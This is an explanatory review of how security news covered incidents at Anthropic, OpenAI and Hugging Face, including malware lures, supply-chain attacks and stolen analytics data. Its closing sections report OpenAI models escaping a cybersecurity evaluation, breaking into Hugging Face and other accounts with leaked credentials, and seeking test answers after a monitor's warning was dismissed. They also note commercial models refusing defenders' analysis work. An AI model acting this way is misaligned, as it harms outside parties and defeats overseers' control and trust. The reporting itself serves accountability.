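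Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* gives the best indication of the campaign's scale. By 7 April, people had downloaded the current version of the malicious file 533 times. The total was higher, because the criminals had replaced earlier versions whose download counts are lost. But a download does not necessarily mean an infection, and some of the 533 may have been by security researchers. Trend Micro also checked 104 GitHub pages created with related keywords within a week of the leak, and confirmed malware on only two.

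Anthropic's mistake gave the campaign a very popular search term, but the campaign had already been running since February under the names of more than 25 products, including video tools and a YouTube downloader. The criminals needed only the publicity from the leak, not any of Anthropic's code, and would have used other bait without it. People who installed Claude Code from Anthropic in the usual way were not the targets.

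The code itself could cause harm more slowly. Zscaler warned that attackers could use it to exploit known flaws in Claude Code more reliably. One such attack could use a project folder designed to steal a programmer's API keys when Claude Code opens it. The concern is reasonable, though Zscaler's analysis documents the fake downloads, not an attack of this kind.

### The Hacker News on the leak

The Hacker News's Claude Code article, whose byline is unconfirmed, is quick and mostly accurate, with the right figures and Anthropic's statement near the top. It mentions that an earlier campaign had used the same two pieces of malware, which helps readers see that the attackers were only using the leak as new bait. It does not mention that the model weights were safe, which would have helped readers who were unsure of the difference between Claude and Claude Code.

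The article's phrase "second major blunder" within a week is fair, since Fortune's report and Shou's post were five days apart and Anthropic attributed both exposures to human error. But the article omits the leak of February 2025, which involved the same mistake as one of these. Two different mistakes in a week could be bad luck, but repeating one within 14 months suggests that Anthropic had not fixed its release process.

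The article is weakest on the five package names. Claude Code's source refers to internal components that were never on npm. Someone trying to build the leaked code would get an error about a missing component, such as color-diff-napi, and might try to install it from npm. Whoever owned that name on npm could then supply any code they liked.

On 31 March a user called pacifier136 registered the names and published empty packages under them. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the security researcher Clément Dumas noticed the account's disposable email address and warned that its owner could add malicious code later. The suspicion was reasonable at the time, but The Hacker News stated it as fact. On 3 April it added that Anthropic appeared to have reserved the names itself.

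Registry records support The Hacker News's update attributing the packages to Anthropic. DepScope's *color-diff-napi* (2026) lists one version, 13 maintainers and the description "This package name has been reserved." Ecosyste.ms' *modifiers-napi* gives the same description for another of the five packages. Thirteen maintainers look more like a company team than a lone attacker, and the single version means that the malicious release Dumas feared had not been published. But neither record names Anthropic, and the disposable address is odd for a large company, so The Hacker News was right to write "appears".

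It should also have corrected the earlier passage, because the claim still appeared elsewhere after the update. A later post by the security company Xygeni, *FauxCode When Your Reverse-Engineered Claude Code Quietly Routes Through the Attacker*, repeats that attackers took the names and lists The Hacker News among its sources.

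## How did suppliers and intruders expose OpenAI and Hugging Face?

DeepSeek and Anthropic left their own data open. OpenAI lost customer data in November 2025 because an intruder broke into its supplier Mixpanel. In spring 2026, malicious code reached OpenAI twice through software that outsiders maintain. Intruders broke into Hugging Face's own systems in 2024 and again in July 2026.

### The theft from Mixpanel

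An analytics provider tracks how people use a company's website. A small program on each page reports what visitors click, which browser they have and which site they came from. OpenAI used Mixpanel for this on platform.openai.com, where developers manage their access to its API.

Mixpanel held names and email addresses, although it could have counted clicks by giving each visitor a random number instead. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists the other data that the thief may have taken: approximate location (city, state and country), operating system and browser, referring websites, and the IDs of users or their organisations. The dataset contained no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details.

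OpenAI warned that criminals could use the data for phishing, which means sending fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or other credentials. The people in this dataset had OpenAI accounts, whereas phishers often write to strangers who have no account with the company they are imitating. Suppose Priya, a developer in Leeds, gets an email that addresses her by name, quotes her organisation's ID and warns her of a login from outside Leeds. These details, which the thief could have taken from the dataset, give her good reason to believe the message. If she then types her password into a fake login page, the thief has her password, which was not in the dataset.

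Mixpanel's intruder had used a similar trick. Apostol reports in *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data* that the breach began with phishing by text message.

Mixpanel detected the attack on 8 or 9 November (OpenAI gives the 9th) and told OpenAI it was investigating. OpenAI did not disclose when it received that first warning. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI published its notice just a day later, but by then the thief had had more than two weeks to use the names and addresses. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its suppliers' security.

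At first, OpenAI said the theft had not affected ChatGPT users. The Decoder and Datamation's *OpenAI Discloses Mixpanel Security Incident Affecting Some API Users* (2025) repeated this. On 19 December OpenAI corrected the notice to include an unspecified "limited number" of ChatGPT users who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the developer site.

OpenAI said it had already contacted these users in November, so only the public notice was wrong. Even so, a ChatGPT user who had read that the theft did not involve ChatGPT, and that fake emails might follow, could reasonably have deleted OpenAI's real warning as a fake. In the corrected notice, OpenAI advises readers to check that messages come from an official OpenAI domain, but one answer mistakenly gives the developer site's address as platform.api.com.

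Lakshmanan does not appear to have covered the theft. The Hacker News's online list of OpenAI stories includes nothing about it and has no entries between 5 November 2025 and 17 January 2026. However, the list is incomplete, since it omits an article the site published in April 2026.

### Tampered software and OpenAI's certificates

The 2023 redis-py fault was an accident in third-party software. In 2026, attackers put malicious code into two other open-source projects that OpenAI used, and both times OpenAI had to replace the certificates that identify its apps.

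When someone opens a newly downloaded app on a Mac, the operating system checks who made it. The developer signs the app with a secret key, and a code-signing certificate confirms that the key belongs to that developer. If anyone later alters the app, the signature no longer matches. Apple also scans apps for malware and approves them, a step called notarization. A thief with OpenAI's certificate and key could sign a program that steals passwords and make it look like the real ChatGPT app.

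The first attack was on Axios, the web-request component that also reached some people who installed Claude Code on 31 March 2026. Programmers download Axios more than 100 million times a week. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*, the attackers took over a lead maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions. Security experts have attributed the attack to North Korean hackers.

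OpenAI's automated process for signing Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of the developer tool Axios, the company disclosed on 10 April in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The process had access to the certificate for ChatGPT's desktop app, the Atlas browser and the coding assistant Codex.

OpenAI blamed two of its own settings. Its process identified a piece of outside software by a label that can later point to different code, instead of by an exact version. It also accepted new packages immediately. The malicious versions of Axios were online for only about three hours, so even a one-day wait would have kept them out.

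OpenAI concluded from the order in which the steps ran that the attackers probably had not obtained the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway, which was sensible given what a thief could have done with it. Cancelling the old one at once could have stopped people from installing genuine OpenAI apps, so OpenAI gave Mac users until 8 May to update. In the meantime it prevented new notarization under the old certificate, so a Mac would have blocked a fake app unless the user overrode the warning.

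Five days after that deadline, OpenAI had to ask Mac users to update again. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) discloses that malware from TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications, had run on two employees' devices. *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages*, from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), links the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which had distributed 84 malicious packages.

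This time the attackers took "limited credential material", which the malware copied from some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI did not say what the credentials were for. It found no sign that anyone had misused them, and it replaced every credential in the affected repositories.

The same repositories held the certificates for OpenAI's apps, and the company replaced those certificates as a precaution. OpenAI wrote that its signing keys "were impacted", which could mean that the attackers copied them or only that the malware could have reached them.

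| | Axios, March 2026 | TanStack, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malicious code ran | The process that signs Mac apps | Two employees' devices |
| What the attackers took | Probably nothing | Limited credentials from internal code repositories |
| What OpenAI replaced as a precaution | The certificate for its Mac apps | Certificates for its Mac, iOS, Windows and Android apps |
| Deadline for Mac users to update | 8 May | 12 June |

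After the Axios attack, OpenAI had started to introduce a minimum age for new packages, along with software to check where packages came from. The two employees' devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download. The minimum age was probably the more useful measure because, according to reports relayed by ThaiCERT, the malware could create valid proof of origin for its own packages.

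The Hacker News covered each notice within three days and got the main facts right, including that only limited credentials left the repositories in May. But the opening sentence of each article made OpenAI sound more certain than it was. OpenAI had written each time that it "found no evidence" that anyone had accessed user data. The Hacker News reported OpenAI as noting that no user data had been compromised, which is a stronger claim because an investigation can miss things. The April article quoted OpenAI's more careful wording right after its opening sentence.

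OpenAI's wording was also generous to the company. In April it said it had found no evidence that its systems were compromised, although malicious code had run inside the process that signs its apps.

The headline of The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate After Malicious Axios Supply Chain Incident* (2026) was slightly premature. It was understandable, because OpenAI had written that it was "revoking and rotating" the certificate, but the old certificate would not fully stop working until 8 May. Mac users who read only the headline could have missed that they had to act before then.

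### Hugging Face's stored secrets in 2024

On 31 May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces earlier that week and suspected that the intruder had reached some of the credentials for users' Spaces apps, which it stores as "secrets". TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* describes these secrets as tokens, API keys and other sensitive data.

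Hugging Face emailed the users whose tokens it had revoked, hired outside forensic experts, and informed law enforcement and data protection authorities. It couldn't cancel any keys for other services, such as OpenAI's API, that users had stored in Spaces, so it recommended that users replace their keys themselves. It also encouraged them to switch to fine-grained tokens, which limit what a thief can do because they give access only to the parts of an account that the user chooses.

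The Hacker News was careful with this story, apart from once calling the company "Hugging Space". It mentioned only "unauthorized access" in its headline, whereas SecurityWeek presented a suspicion as fact in its headline, *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*. Hugging Face did not immediately answer when SC Media, another security news site, asked how many users the breach had affected and where it had come from. No fuller public account of the incident is known.

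### The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face

Far more information is available about the second breach, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their cybersecurity abilities and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. It had found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' or partners' data, and recommended that users replace their access tokens as a precaution.

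The attack came from OpenAI's models, whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for the test. Hugging Face had known that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model it used. It had wrongly suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or a freely downloadable model without restrictions.

The Hacker News published its article on 20 July. A copy on the MalwareTips forum follows Hugging Face's notice closely and includes the reassuring finding about public models, but it does not mention the unfinished check on customers' data, which was probably the most important open question for those customers. The article has several sentences on a problem in Hugging Face's investigation. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attacker's commands because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2,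 a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

The article was out of date within a day because, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible and had been looking for the answers to their test. The post's title, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, could suggest an announcement about cooperation instead. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read AI blog, wrote more bluntly that OpenAI "confesses" in the post.

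It is unclear whether The Hacker News ever updated its article. In the forum copy, the model is still unknown, and The Hacker News' incomplete list of OpenAI stories includes nothing about OpenAI's acknowledgement that one of its models caused the breach. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) retold the early version on 21 July, the same day as that acknowledgement. Readers of either would have needed a later report, such as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), to learn who was responsible.

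### Two accounts of the same breach

A commentary in CyberScoop pointed out that the public almost never gets accounts from both sides of an intrusion. In this case it did, but Hugging Face gave its account first and in much more detail.

Hugging Face published a long report on 27 July. It included a timeline of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026).

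OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report, but its own update of 28 July was seven bullet points. Forlini noted that OpenAI was under heavy pressure to publish more and had promised to do so in the coming weeks.

In the seven points, OpenAI disclosed that the models had used credentials publicly visible online to enter four accounts on four other services, which it did not name, and a few more accounts during other tests. It also clarified that the "pre-release model" it had mentioned on 21 July was an internal prototype that it had never planned to release and had since deactivated.

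OpenAI released its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its acknowledgement, while Hugging Face published a detailed account 11 days after its first notice. Some of OpenAI's delay is understandable, because it had to investigate its own network as well as the effects on other companies. It asked the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, and arranged for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own conclusions.

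OpenAI's later technical report, at more than 30 pages, is much more informative than its July statement. It dates OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity to 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on 20 July. The July statement had said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", without giving a date, so many readers will have assumed that OpenAI noticed the problem at about the same time as Hugging Face.

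OpenAI conceded in the report that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to a faster response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's own chronology supports Sabin's harsher reading. On 27 June, two weeks before the models got into Hugging Face's production systems, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the test did not need to stop.
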